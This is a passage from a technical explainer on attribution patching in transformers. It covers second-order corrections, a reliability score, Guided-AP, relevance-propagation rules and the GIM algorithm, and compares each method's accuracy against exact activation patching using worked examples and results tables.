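The compute needed to integrate over all components at once doesn't depend on how many there are. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) scored all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds with EAP and 4.9 seconds with EAP-IG. They estimate that integrating separately for each head, with ten points, would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads.

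### A second-order correction

Instead of sampling the slope along the path, Zhang and Wang estimate how fast it changes at the start. They extend the Taylor expansion behind AtP by one term:

```
M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ  +  ½ δᵀHδ  +  remainder
```

The first term is the AtP estimate, Δ̂. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's activation, so the second term measures how much the slope changes in the direction of the patch. If H changes by at most a constant L₃ times the distance moved, the remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6.

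For a head with 64 output dimensions, H has 4,096 entries, but the correction needs only the product Hδ:

1. Run the model and backpropagate to get the gradient g at the component, keeping the computation graph of this backward pass.
2. Take the dot product g · δ, which is a single number.
3. Backpropagate from this number to the same activation, which gives Hδ.
4. Take the dot product of δ with the result, halve it and add it to the AtP estimate.

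The correction can overshoot when the patch is large. The multi-step form therefore divides the patch into K equal pieces, applies the correction to each piece starting from where the previous one ended, and adds up the results. This reduces the error bound by a factor of K² but requires K forward passes and 2K backward passes.

Suppose the output rises and levels off as 1 − e⁻ᵃ, starting from a = 0, much like the edges that Syed and colleagues examined. The estimates for a small and a large patch are then:

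| Method | Patch of size 1 | Patch of size 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| AtP | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Second-order, one step | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| Second-order, five steps | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | 0.63 | 0.95 |

On the large patch, the one-step correction even gives the wrong sign, because it treats the slope as continuing to fall at its initial rate, while the real slope levels off near zero.

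H needs to describe the whole network after the component. The curvature of the neuron's own activation function is easy to compute, but Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, much worse than no correction. They conclude that local fixes such as AtP* are incomplete. However, their experiment concerned neurons, and AtP* doesn't rely on a local second derivative for queries and keys, because it recomputes the softmax exactly.

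### How accurate the correction is

Zhang and Wang tested attention heads in models from GPT-2 small up to 9 billion parameters on IOI, fact completion, and "greater-than", where the model must complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" with a later year. Their counterfactual swapped the names for IOI and replaced the third token with a random one for the other two tasks. The output was the log-probability of the correct token.

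Their main measure takes the five heads with the largest exact effects, averages the absolute error of the estimates for those heads and divides by the range of the exact effects. Some of the results, in percent, were:

| Model and task | AtP | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients per head, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Gemma-2 2B, IOI | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 |
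| Llama-3.1 8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Gemma-2 2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |

The five-step correction does very well on IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama. When each method used ten backward passes per head, it matched integrated gradients on seven of nine tasks and beat it on two. On IOI in Pythia-410M, a single step raised the error from AtP's 22% to 47%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to unusually large patches, as in the right-hand column of the example above. They report that three or more steps eliminate the overshoot, and five steps brought the error down to 18%, slightly below AtP's.

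The results on facts are harder to explain, because integrated gradients should converge to exact patching but leaves errors of 41% and 64%. Using more points doesn't always help either. On IOI in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.26% with ten points and 18.47% with 35. If finer integration doesn't reduce the error, something other than curvature may be contributing to it, such as numerical precision or a mismatch in how the experiment computes the estimates and the reference. The ten-point result also undermines one of the paper's headline comparisons, in which the five-step correction has a lower error than 35-point integrated gradients with less than a third of the computation. Ten-point integrated gradients had a lower error than both.

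Over all heads, not only the top five, the one-step correction reduced the median error by 72 to 90%, but the initial error was only 4 to 7%. Zhang and Wang also compared the correction with AtP* on Pythia-410M, where the head errors were 4.4% for AtP, 2.9% for AtP* and 1.0% for the correction. They had to write their own version of AtP*, and they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation moves to a different region, whereas the original drops one layer at a time. The 2.9% may therefore not be a fair result for AtP*. GIM, which targets joint effects, did worse than plain AtP on 12 of 13 tasks.

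For circuit discovery, a correction matters only if it moves a component across the cut-off. For example, head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 small has the seventh-largest effect on IOI by exact patching (0.765), but AtP estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. (Zhang and Wang label it a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues list it among the heads that attend to the previous token.) With a cut-off at 20 heads, AtP already recovered 95% of the right heads, and the correction recovered all of them.

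### A score for flagging bad estimates

The same second-order term can serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score, although high values mean low reliability:

```
R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |Δ̂|)
```

R is the size of the correction relative to the size of the AtP estimate. If R is far below 1, the first omitted term is small and AtP is probably accurate. If R is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. For the misranked head in layer 4, R is (0.404 − 0.174) / 0.174 = 1.32. If the AtP estimate is exactly zero, R is treated as infinite and the component is always flagged.

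They recommend a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3. On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, they tested how well R > 0.3 detects estimates that are off by more than 50%. It flagged 40% of the components, with a recall of 89% and a precision of 36%. At these rates, about 162 of every 1,000 components have estimates that are off by more than 50%. The score flags 400 components, including 144 of these, and misses the other 18.

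This is a useful filter when followed by a check that takes little compute, but a flag doesn't prove an error. The threshold may also not carry over to other settings. Elsewhere in the paper, R > 0.3 flags only 7% of the components in the same model, and correcting those reduces the median error by 10%. Anyone who uses the score should check what share of components it flags on their own model before relying on a fixed threshold.

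The numerator of R contains the same product δᵀHδ as the one-step correction, so using R to decide where to apply that correction saves no compute. Flagging components with R saves compute only if the next step takes more compute than R, as the multi-step correction and exact patching of many components do.

### What the correction costs

Zhang and Wang describe the one-step correction as costing about three times as much as AtP, because a single product Hδ can serve all components at once. But a joint product doesn't isolate the individual effects. If one differentiates with respect to all components together, the term for component i is

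```
½ δᵢᵀ Σ_j H_ij δ_j  =  ½ δᵢᵀ H_ii δᵢ  +  ½ Σ_{j≠i} δᵢᵀ H_ij δ_j
```

Only the first part belongs to the individual effect. The second consists of interactions with every other component. Computing the first part alone requires a separate product for each component, which takes one forward pass and two backward passes, whereas patching that component exactly takes only one forward pass.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, estimated each component's own curvature by giving the patches random signs, so that the interactions average out over many products. On IOI in Qwen3-8B, the median ratio of a head's interactions to its own curvature rose from 6 with 32 heads to 77 with all 1,152. Because the interactions are so much larger, a few products give a very noisy estimate for any single head.

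They also timed the methods on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2 9B, which has 14,336 of them per layer. These results are for IOI, with the error given as a share of the total exact effects. Each partial method corrected or patched the neurons with the largest AtP estimates.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| AtP | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patching of as many neurons as fit in the time | 1.29% | 2.6 |
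| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336. The gap depends partly on the implementation. In another experiment, one product took as long as about 15 exact measurements, but the measurements ran in batches of 16 while the products ran one at a time. Better batching might narrow the gap, but it wouldn't change the number of passes. Exact patching is the better choice whenever one wants the effect of a particular component.

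### Learning from a few exact measurements

The obvious way to use a limited number of exact measurements is to patch the components with the largest AtP estimates. Zhang and colleagues propose Guided-AP, which also uses the measurements to correct the estimates for components it doesn't patch. It relies on AtP's errors often having the same sign for most components on a prompt.

The method makes 256 measurements for each layer and prompt. It sorts the neurons by the size of their AtP estimate, divides them into eight equal groups and patches eight random neurons from each group, 64 in total. It adds the median error of this sample as a correction to the estimate of every unpatched neuron. It uses the other 192 measurements to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

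The sample must be random because neurons with large estimates have atypical errors. Using the median of those errors to correct the other neurons made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Sampling at random also leaves fewer measurements for the top-ranked neurons, so the method helps only if the shared error is large enough to make up for that.

On Gemma-2 9B, it lowered the average error by 17% for IOI, 26% for facts and 20% for subject–verb agreement, compared with patching only the top neurons for the same total runtime. These gains therefore already account for the time spent on the sample. On Qwen3 14B and 32B, the reductions were between 11 and 24%. Part of the gain comes from rounding in the reference values. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the final readout at higher precision, the improvement on Gemma was 10 to 23%.

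The original error was small. On IOI, AtP was off by about 1.5% of the total effect, and Guided-AP reduced this to just under 1%. Both Guided-AP and the simpler method identified the ten most important neurons almost perfectly. The correction helps someone who needs accurate values for every neuron in a layer, but it is unlikely to change which neurons go into a circuit.

A second version uses exact measurements on a few earlier prompts to correct the estimate of a head's average effect over all the others. This can work if the head's error recurs from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 measurements for each of three tasks in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For facts, the correction lowered the error of the average effects by 75 to 79% compared with plain AtP. For IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. They had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimated effect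 was large, and its errors on those prompts may not have been typical.

They also used the learned errors to decide which heads to patch on new prompts. With 16 measurements per prompt over a projected 10,000 prompts, this lowered the error for IOI by 12% in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B. It did worse on facts in both models.

The learning itself uses compute, so it is only worthwhile with enough prompts. Where correcting the averages helped, the projected number of prompts needed to make up for that compute was between about 500 and 2,700. For choosing what to patch, it was between 1,900 and 24,000 at the smallest budget. With 100 prompts, using the same compute to patch the top heads was always better. Many circuit analyses use only a few hundred prompts, so the version that works within one prompt is more relevant to them.

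### A procedure

Zhang and Wang recommend screening all components with AtP, flagging the doubtful ones and correcting only those. Given the costs above, it makes sense to use their correction mainly for deciding what to patch, and to let exact patching settle the values. First, though, multiply the number of components by the number of prompt pairs. All 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 100 pairs require 14,400 short forward passes, which is few enough to patch everything and skip the rest. For larger problems:

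1. Screen every component with AtP. Recompute the softmax for queries and keys, and take neurons after their activation function. Average absolute values over prompt pairs, and keep the signed averages as well if the direction of the effect matters. Add GradDrop if there is only one pair.
2. Flag the components near the cut-off and those with R above about 0.3. One joint product Hδ gives a rough R for all components. It includes interactions, but some false alarms are acceptable at this stage.
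3. Correct the flagged estimates with the one-step term, which the previous step has already produced, and rank the components again. Don't trust the correction where R is close to 1 or higher. Those components should be first in line for patching. If the values of all components matter, patch a random sample too and shift the unpatched estimates by its median error.
4. Verify by patching the top components exactly, continuing some way past the cut-off, and replace their estimates with the measured effects.

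Verification still can't find a component that the earlier steps scored near zero and didn't flag. To address this, Kramár and colleagues suggest patching many random subsets of the remaining components and comparing, for each component, the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect that the ranking could have missed. They used this test to bound the effects of all components outside the top 1,024.

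The test assumes that the effects of the components in a subset roughly add up. Two redundant heads break this assumption, because a subset containing both can have a large effect even though each head alone has none.

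## Changing backpropagation to capture joint effects

The second-order correction and AtP* both add a calculation to attribution patching to make its estimates more accurate. Another family of methods keeps the attribution patching formula and changes the derivatives in it. The forward pass is unchanged, but the backward pass uses a different rule in place of the true derivative for some operations. The score is still an activation difference times a coefficient, so these methods need the same two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

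Most of these rules freeze a quantity, which means treating it as a constant during backpropagation. It keeps its normal value in the forward pass, but no gradient flows back through it. In PyTorch, which most of this work uses, this takes one call to `detach`.

### Relevance propagation

The rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 to explain the decisions of image classifiers. LRP starts with the output score and distributes it backward, layer by layer, among the activations that produced it. The relevance of activation a_i is

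```
R_i = a_i · ρ_i
```

where the coefficient ρ_i takes the place of the gradient. The main requirement is conservation, meaning that the relevances in each layer add up to the same total. Ordinary gradients meet this requirement in a linear layer without a bias. They fail it in a normalization layer, where relevance vanishes, and in a product of two activations, where it doubles.

Ali and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, dealt with this by freezing both the normalization factor and the attention weights. *AttnLRP* (2024), by Achtibat and colleagues, instead passes relevance through the softmax, so that queries and keys receive a share, and splits relevance equally between the factors of a product. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, brought such rules into patching. Their method, relevance patching, replaces the gradient in the AtP formula with the LRP coefficient:

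```
I(n) ≈ (n(x̃) − n(x)) · ρ_n
```

In this step, LRP multiplies the coefficient by the whole activation, which estimates the effect of setting the activation to zero. Patching instead sets the activation to its counterfactual value, which is rarely zero. A rule that is exact for zeroing can therefore be wrong for patching, and this difference causes most of the drawbacks described below.

### Freezing the normalization factor

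For layer normalization, the rule is

```
y_i = (x_i − mean(x)) / [ √(var(x) + ε) ]const
```

where the brackets mark the frozen part and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mean still passes gradients, but the divisor doesn't. For RMSNorm, the whole operation becomes a multiplication by a fixed number.

To see why, suppose the stream has two numbers, and one component writes (3, 0) while another writes (0, 4). The stream is then (3, 4), which has length 5. Up to a constant, RMSNorm divides by this length and returns (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the stream by any positive number doesn't change the result, so the gradient in the direction of the stream is zero. If we use ordinary gradients to estimate how setting both components to zero changes the first output, we therefore get zero, although that output would actually fall from 0.6 to 0. LRP researchers call this relevance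 collapse. Freezing the divisor gives the correct estimate of −0.6.

Freezing also helps when a patch leaves the length of the stream unchanged. If the first component's output changes from (3, 0) to (−3, 0), the length is still 5, and the first output changes by −1.2, from 0.6 to −0.6. The frozen estimate is exactly −1.2. The ordinary gradient gives −0.77 because it extrapolates from the start of the change, where the stream is getting shorter. Matched counterfactuals often produce streams of similar length, so this case is probably common in circuit analysis.

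The frozen estimate is inaccurate when a patch changes the stream's length. Removing the first component changes the stream to (0, 4) and raises the second output from 0.8 to 1.0. The frozen estimate of this rise is zero, whereas the ordinary gradient captures the rise but overestimates it at 0.29. The rise is the self-repair by rescaling that Rushing and Nanda measured. In the earlier example of a head that contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, the frozen estimate of removing it is −0.5, but the true effect is −0.31. Edin and colleagues want the −0.5 because they regard the rescaling as compensation that hides the head's importance, but predicting the result of the ablation requires the −0.31.

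### Freezing attention weights

The rule of Ali and colleagues for attention is

```
o = [ s ]const · V
```

The head's output is then a weighted sum of the values with fixed weights. This sum is linear in the values, so changing them changes the output by exactly the predicted amount. In the original head, the input affects the output through both the values and the weights, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues explain that correlations between these two routes can break conservation.

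The rule discards every effect that acts through queries and keys, so every edge into a query or key input gets a score of zero. In GPT-2 small, this applies to 20,880 of the 32,491 edges, or 64%. The IOI heads that steer the name movers' attention away from "John" therefore get no credit for doing so. Edin and colleagues object to the rule for this reason, and their own method keeps the path through queries and keys. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the rule among those available for transformers but didn't use it in their experiments.

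Freezing can still be reasonable if the analysis doesn't claim to explain attention. A prominent example is the attribution graph, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. They replace the model's MLP layers with a trained substitute whose units, called features, are easier to interpret than neurons. Each graph covers one prompt, and its edges show how strongly one feature directly affects another. They freeze the attention weights and normalization factors at their values on that prompt, which makes the direct effect of one feature on the input of another linear. Each edge therefore describes the model with its attention held fixed. A graph can show that a head moved information from "Mary" to the last position, but not why the head attended to "Mary". Ameisen and colleagues list these missing attention circuits as a limitation.

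### The identity rule for activation functions

GELU, the activation function in GPT-2's MLP layers, multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. SiLU, which is common in newer models, multiplies x by a similar S-shaped function. The identity rule freezes this second factor:

```
GELU(x) = x · [ Φ(x) ]const
```

The coefficient in the backward pass is then Φ(x) instead of the slope of the curve. Φ(x) is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point on the curve, so the estimate is exact when x is changed to zero.

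GELU's slope and the identity rule's factor, Φ(x), can differ in sign. GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so its slope is negative below about −0.75, while Φ(x) is always between 0 and 1. Suppose a patch moves a neuron's input from −1 to 1. The output rises by 1.00. The slope at −1 is −0.083, so the gradient predicts a drop of 0.17. The identity rule predicts a rise of 0.32, which is too small but has the right sign.

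The identity rule can also predict the wrong direction of change where the ordinary gradient predicts the right one. If the input to GELU moves from −1 to −2, the output rises by 0.11. The ordinary gradient predicts a rise of 0.08, and the identity rule predicts a drop of 0.16. These errors are limited because GELU never falls far below zero, whereas an input that crosses into the positive range can change the output much more.

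### Halving gradients at products

Edin and colleagues explain the last rule with a single attention score, computed from one number X that feeds both the query and the key. With X = 3, W_Q = 4 and W_K = 5:

```
Q = 3 · 4 = 12
K = 3 · 5 = 15
A = Q · K = 180
```

Replacing X with zero lowers A by 180. By the product rule, the gradient is W_Q · K + Q · W_K = 60 + 60 = 120, and multiplying it by the change in X of 3 gives an estimate of 360, twice the true drop. Each term contributes the full 180 because setting either Q or K to zero is enough to make A zero. Halving the gradient gives the correct estimate of 180.

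In general, the rule divides the gradient by the number of factors. For a product of x and g, one can implement it by freezing half of the result:

```
y = ½ · (x · g) + ½ · [ x · g ]const
```

In edge attribution patching, the query and the key have separate edges, and halving changes the score of each. In the example, patching either edge alone to zero lowers A by 180. The ordinary gradient estimates both individual effects correctly, but they add up to 360. Halving gives each edge 90, which is wrong for either edge alone but adds up to the joint effect of 180. Each edge's score is then its average effect over the two orders of removal, because whichever edge is removed first lowers A by 180 and the other then has no effect. Such averages are called Shapley values, and Edin and colleagues note that AttnLRP uses them to justify the same rule.

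But halving is exact only if the counterfactual is zero. If X changes from 3 to 2, A falls from 180 to 80. The ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 120 and the halved one a drop of 60, while the true drop is 100. Halving gives the better estimate here only if the counterfactual X is below 1.5, half the original value. A patch that changes a small part of an activation is closer to the case where the ordinary gradient works.

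Edin and colleagues also call the correction an oversimplification. When a component contributes a lot to the query and little to the key, the product is nearly linear, so halving removes half of an effect that the gradient had estimated correctly. They defend the halving with tests on input tokens, in which leaving it out usually made the attributions less faithful.

### How well relevance patching matches activation patching

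Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested relevance patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, with the two names swapped in the counterfactual and the logit difference as the metric. They patched the residual stream and the outputs of attention layers and MLP layers, and calculated the correlation between the estimated and exact effects. Each cell shows the correlation for AtP, then for relevance patching.

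| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 → 0.97 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
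| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

The most striking result is for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rises from 0.006 to 0.956. GPT-2 Large also improves substantially on attention outputs, but the gains there are mostly small because AtP already did well, and in GPT-2 Small relevance patching did slightly worse. The weakest results are for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. Relevance patching improved all three of its correlations, but none is above 0.63, so these results don't show that the method works reliably at that size.

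Rezaei Jafari and colleagues achieved the gains in the GPT-2 and Pythia models with only two changes to the backward pass. They froze the normalization factor and applied the identity rule. For Qwen and Gemma, whose MLP layers have a gate, they also used halving, but only at the gate. They kept the ordinary gradient through the softmax in all the models, so the gains can't come from a better treatment of attention. They tested the first two changes only in combination, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

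A few extreme estimates can make a correlation low even if most of the others are good. In GPT-2 Small, these probably come from the first MLP layer, where Nanda had already found that linear estimates fail. This layer acts as an extension of the token embedding, so replacing its output is almost like replacing the token. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so it would still be 1 if every estimate were half the true effect. The table is therefore good evidence that relevance patching finds the right layers and positions, but someone who needs the size of an effect has to check it separately.

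Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the method to find circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, for example the choice between "likes" and "like" after "The athlete that the managers". They built these circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few pieces that are easier to interpret. They selected features on 300 examples and tested the circuits on 100 others. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

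These circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, which takes about ten times as many backward passes. For circuits made of neurons, relevance patching did somewhat better. This is evidence about joint effects, since the test ablates everything outside the circuit together. But the evidence comes from one small model. The evaluation also left out the first third of each circuit, because early layers often respond to specific words that may not recur in the test examples.

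### The GIM algorithm

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), by Edin and colleagues, combines the frozen normalization factor and the halving rule with a new rule for the softmax. The new rule addresses the vanishing gradients that attention self-repair causes. It calculates the softmax derivative as if attention were more evenly spread, rather than freezing the attention weights.

It does this by dividing the scores by a temperature T before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the weights more even, so positions that had almost no weight now contribute to the derivative. Their values are likely to differ from those of the dominant positions, so the differences g_j − g_k no longer cancel.

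Applied to edges, the whole procedure is:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store every component's output ã_i.
2. Run it on the original prompt with the ordinary softmax. Store every output a_i and the divisor σ of every normalization layer, and compute the output of interest z.
3. Go backward from the last layer to the first, using the ordinary derivative except in these places:
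   - At a normalization layer, divide the incoming gradient by the stored σ and ignore the effect of the input on σ.
   - At the product of attention weights and values, halve the gradients that go to each.
   - At the softmax, recompute the weights as s′ = softmax(a / T) with T = 2, and use s′ in place of s in the derivative.
   - At the product of queries and keys, halve the gradients that go to each.
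   - At the gate of an MLP layer, halve the gradients that go to both factors.
4. Score every edge with the usual formula, I_ij = (a_i − ã_i) · ∂z/∂h_j.

The softmax step replaces the derivative from the section on self-repair with

```
∂z/∂a_j ≈ s′_j Σ_{k≠j} s′_k (g_j − g_k)
```

The higher temperature doesn't affect the forward pass, so the model's output and stored activations stay the same. Storing the divisors and recomputing the softmax adds little work compared with the rest of the backward pass.

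Each product that a gradient passes through halves it. A gradient reaches a value through one product, at half its ordinary size, and a query or key through two, at a quarter, apart from the effect of the temperature. The PyPI page for the released package, *gim explain*, lists a matching default factor of 0.25 for queries, along with a temperature of 2 and frozen normalization. The same explanation of the factors appears in PyHealth, a library with an independent version of GIM.

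The halving compounds across layers. If a component's effect passes through the values of three later heads in turn, its gradient is an eighth of the ordinary one. GIM thus gives less weight to long indirect paths relative to a component's direct effect on the output. Whether this is right depends on how much the other factors in those products change at the same time.

Edin and colleagues chose the temperature of 2 by trying the method on Gemma-2 2B with two datasets. Later tests on other models and datasets showed that the best value varies and that very high temperatures worsen the results. It is best to tune the temperature, with 2 as a sensible default.

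### The three-position example again

The head from the section on self-repair has scores (4, 4, 0), values (1, 1, 0) and output z. Lowering either high score alone to 0 reduces z by 0.009, and lowering both reduces it by 0.324.

At temperature 2, the softmax works with the scores (2, 2, 0) and gives the weights (0.468, 0.468, 0.063). The derivative for either of the high scores is then

```
0.468 · 0.063 · (1 − 0) = 0.0297
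```

compared with 0.0045 for the ordinary gradient. Multiplying by the change of 4 gives 0.119 for one score and 0.237 for both. This is much closer to the true joint effect than the ordinary estimate of 0.036.

The published algorithm doesn't specify whether the derivative of softmax(a / T) keeps the factor of 1/T from the chain rule. Keeping it would reduce the estimate for both scores to 0.119. It can also alter the ranking, because it reduces every score that passes through a query or key but leaves the scores of direct paths through values unchanged. Anyone who wants to reproduce the results should therefore check the released code.

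| Temperature | Predicted drop for both scores | With the factor 1/T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary gradient) | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.237 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.131 |
| True joint effect | 0.324 | 0.324 |

At temperature 4, the version without the factor overshoots. The rule doesn't depend on the size of the actual change, so no single temperature can be correct for every head. These figures cover only the softmax rule. The full method halves the gradient again at the product of weights and values, which would turn 0.237 into 0.119 even without the factor 1/T. That halving assumes that the values change along with the weights, which they don't in this example.

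Edin and colleagues identified cases of attention self-repair in Llama-3.2 1B. In these cases, the estimates at temperature 2 followed the joint effect of the two largest scores more closely than ordinary gradients did. Because they chose these cases for showing self-repair, the result shows that the rule works as intended where the problem exists, but not how it behaves for heads without redundant positions.

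### When scores change together

GIM's central assumption is that a change affects all the interacting attention scores at once. If only one of the two high scores in the example changes, the true effect is 0.009, and GIM's estimate of 0.119 is more than ten times that. The ordinary gradient gives 0.018, only twice the true effect. Edin and colleagues leave predicting which scores a change will affect to future work.

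The assumption is more plausible for some components than for others. A query affects every attention score computed from its position, so a single patch to the query can easily lower both high scores. In that case, the query's individual effect is 0.324, and the softmax rule improves the estimate even by the standard of activation patching. AtP* does better still, getting exactly 0.324 because it recomputes the weights with the counterfactual query. A key affects only the scores for attention to its own position. If a component changes only the key for the first "Mary", the other positions can compensate, and GIM will overstate the component's individual effect.

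GIM corrects two kinds of interaction that lead to opposite errors. When positions are redundant, either one is enough, so their individual effects add up to less than the joint effect, and GIM raises the scores. In a product, both factors are necessary, so the individual effects add up to more than the joint effect, and GIM lowers the scores. In both cases, GIM is designed to move the scores away from the individual effects.

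### Why GIM is inaccurate for single heads

We should therefore expect GIM to do badly when the standard of comparison is the effect of patching one head. Zhang and Wang found this on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, all with a statistically significant difference. These are some of the errors for the five most important heads, as a percentage of the range of exact effects:

| Model and task | AtP | GIM |
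|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 54.71 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, IOI | 19.78 | 30.56 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, facts | 53.19 | 71.35 |
| Gemma-2 9B, facts | 60.82 | 89.50 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, greater-than | 19.51 | 21.17 |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.06 | 41.35 |

The last row is the exception. Part of the error could come from scale, since a method that halves every score has a large error by this measure even if it ranks the heads perfectly. But GIM also ranked single heads worse than AtP did. Zhang and Wang counted how many of the five most important heads each method found, which doesn't depend on scale. On IOI in GPT-2 small, GIM found 74.8% of them on average and AtP found 87.6%. For facts in Llama-3.1 8B, the figures were 24.4% and 46.2%.

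Zhang and Wang don't take this as evidence against GIM's intended use, which is to find the edges that make up a faithful circuit. They treat accuracy for single components as a different objective. The firing squad example from the section on self-repair shows why the two objectives conflict. A method that correctly attributes the death to both soldiers must give different results from a test that prevents one shot at a time, because the other shot is still fatal.

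The exact numbers warrant some caution. Zhang and Wang state that they followed the public implementation, but they describe only a change to the softmax derivative and don't mention the frozen normalization or the halving, so it is unclear whether they tested the full method. They also report a contrary result from a separate comparison on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, where GIM lowered the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6% and for neurons from 35.2% to 31.4%. This comparison covers components in general instead of the five most important heads, so GIM may help with the many small effects while distorting the few large ones. Zhang and Wang don't explain the difference.

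Relevance patching freezes the same normalization factor as GIM but agrees with activation patching better than AtP does, which also seems to conflict with the result for single heads. Relevance patching and GIM differ mainly in attention. In their experiments, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left the softmax derivative alone and halved gradients only at MLP gates, so they made none of the changes that GIM uses to account for joint effects in attention. Freezing the normalization factor can make an estimate of an individual effect more accurate when a patch hardly changes the length of the stream, as in the example where the frozen estimate was exactly −1.2.

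The tests also measured different things. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reported correlations for the effects of whole layers' outputs and the residual stream, and their largest gains were outside attention. Zhang and Wang measured absolute errors for single heads and left relevance patching out of their comparison because it works at a different level of detail. These results don't show how relevance patching would perform on single heads by Zhang and Wang's measure.

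The rules can be switched on separately. Freezing the normalization factor and using the identity rule are worth trying for approximating activation patching, and a few exact patches will show whether they help on a given model. The softmax rule and the halving at attention products make sense for finding a circuit that will be tested by joint ablation, but their scores shouldn't be reported as the effect of removing one head.

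## Attributing an output to input tokens

The modified backward pass can also show which words of a prompt an answer depends on. The components are then the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Edin and colleagues score token i with

```
I_i = (e_i − ẽ_i) · ∂z/∂e_i
```

where e_i is the token's embedding, ẽ_i is the embedding that replaces it, and z is the output, such as the logit of the predicted answer. GIM changes the gradient in the same way as for edges, and one backward pass scores every token. With ordinary gradients and a replacement of zero, the formula is an older method called gradient times input. *Attribution patching* is a later name for the same approximation, as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out.

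Edin and colleagues use the embedding of the whitespace token as ẽ_i at every position, so the score estimates how much it matters that the prompt contains a given word at all. A matched counterfactual prompt would be of little use here because the two IOI prompts differ in only one token, which makes e_i − ẽ_i zero for all the others. For the token that differs, the IOI pair shows how much it matters that the name is "John" rather than "Mary".

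### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers usually test a ranking of tokens by deleting tokens, because nobody knows in advance which ones a language model relied on. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of texts in which people have marked the evidence for each answer, defines two measures for this. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted answer's probability when the top-ranked tokens are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens are kept, so a low value is good. *ERASER* averages each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens.

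Edin and colleagues replace one token at a time with whitespace until none is left:

```
Comp = 1/(N · f(x)) · Σ_i [ f(x) − f(x without the i highest-ranked tokens) ]
Suff = 1/(N · f(x)) · Σ_i [ f(x) − f(x without the i lowest-ranked tokens) ]
```

Here N is the number of tokens and f is the model's output. Removing the lowest-ranked tokens is the same as keeping the others, so this still measures sufficiency. But the average covers sets of all sizes instead of only small ones, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

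Suppose a model's output for "a sweet funny film" is 1.0, made up of 0.4 from "funny", 0.3 from "sweet", 0.2 from "film" and 0.1 from "a". If the attribution method gets all four right, the drops are:

| Tokens removed | Highest-ranked first | Lowest-ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 (funny) | 0.1 (a) |
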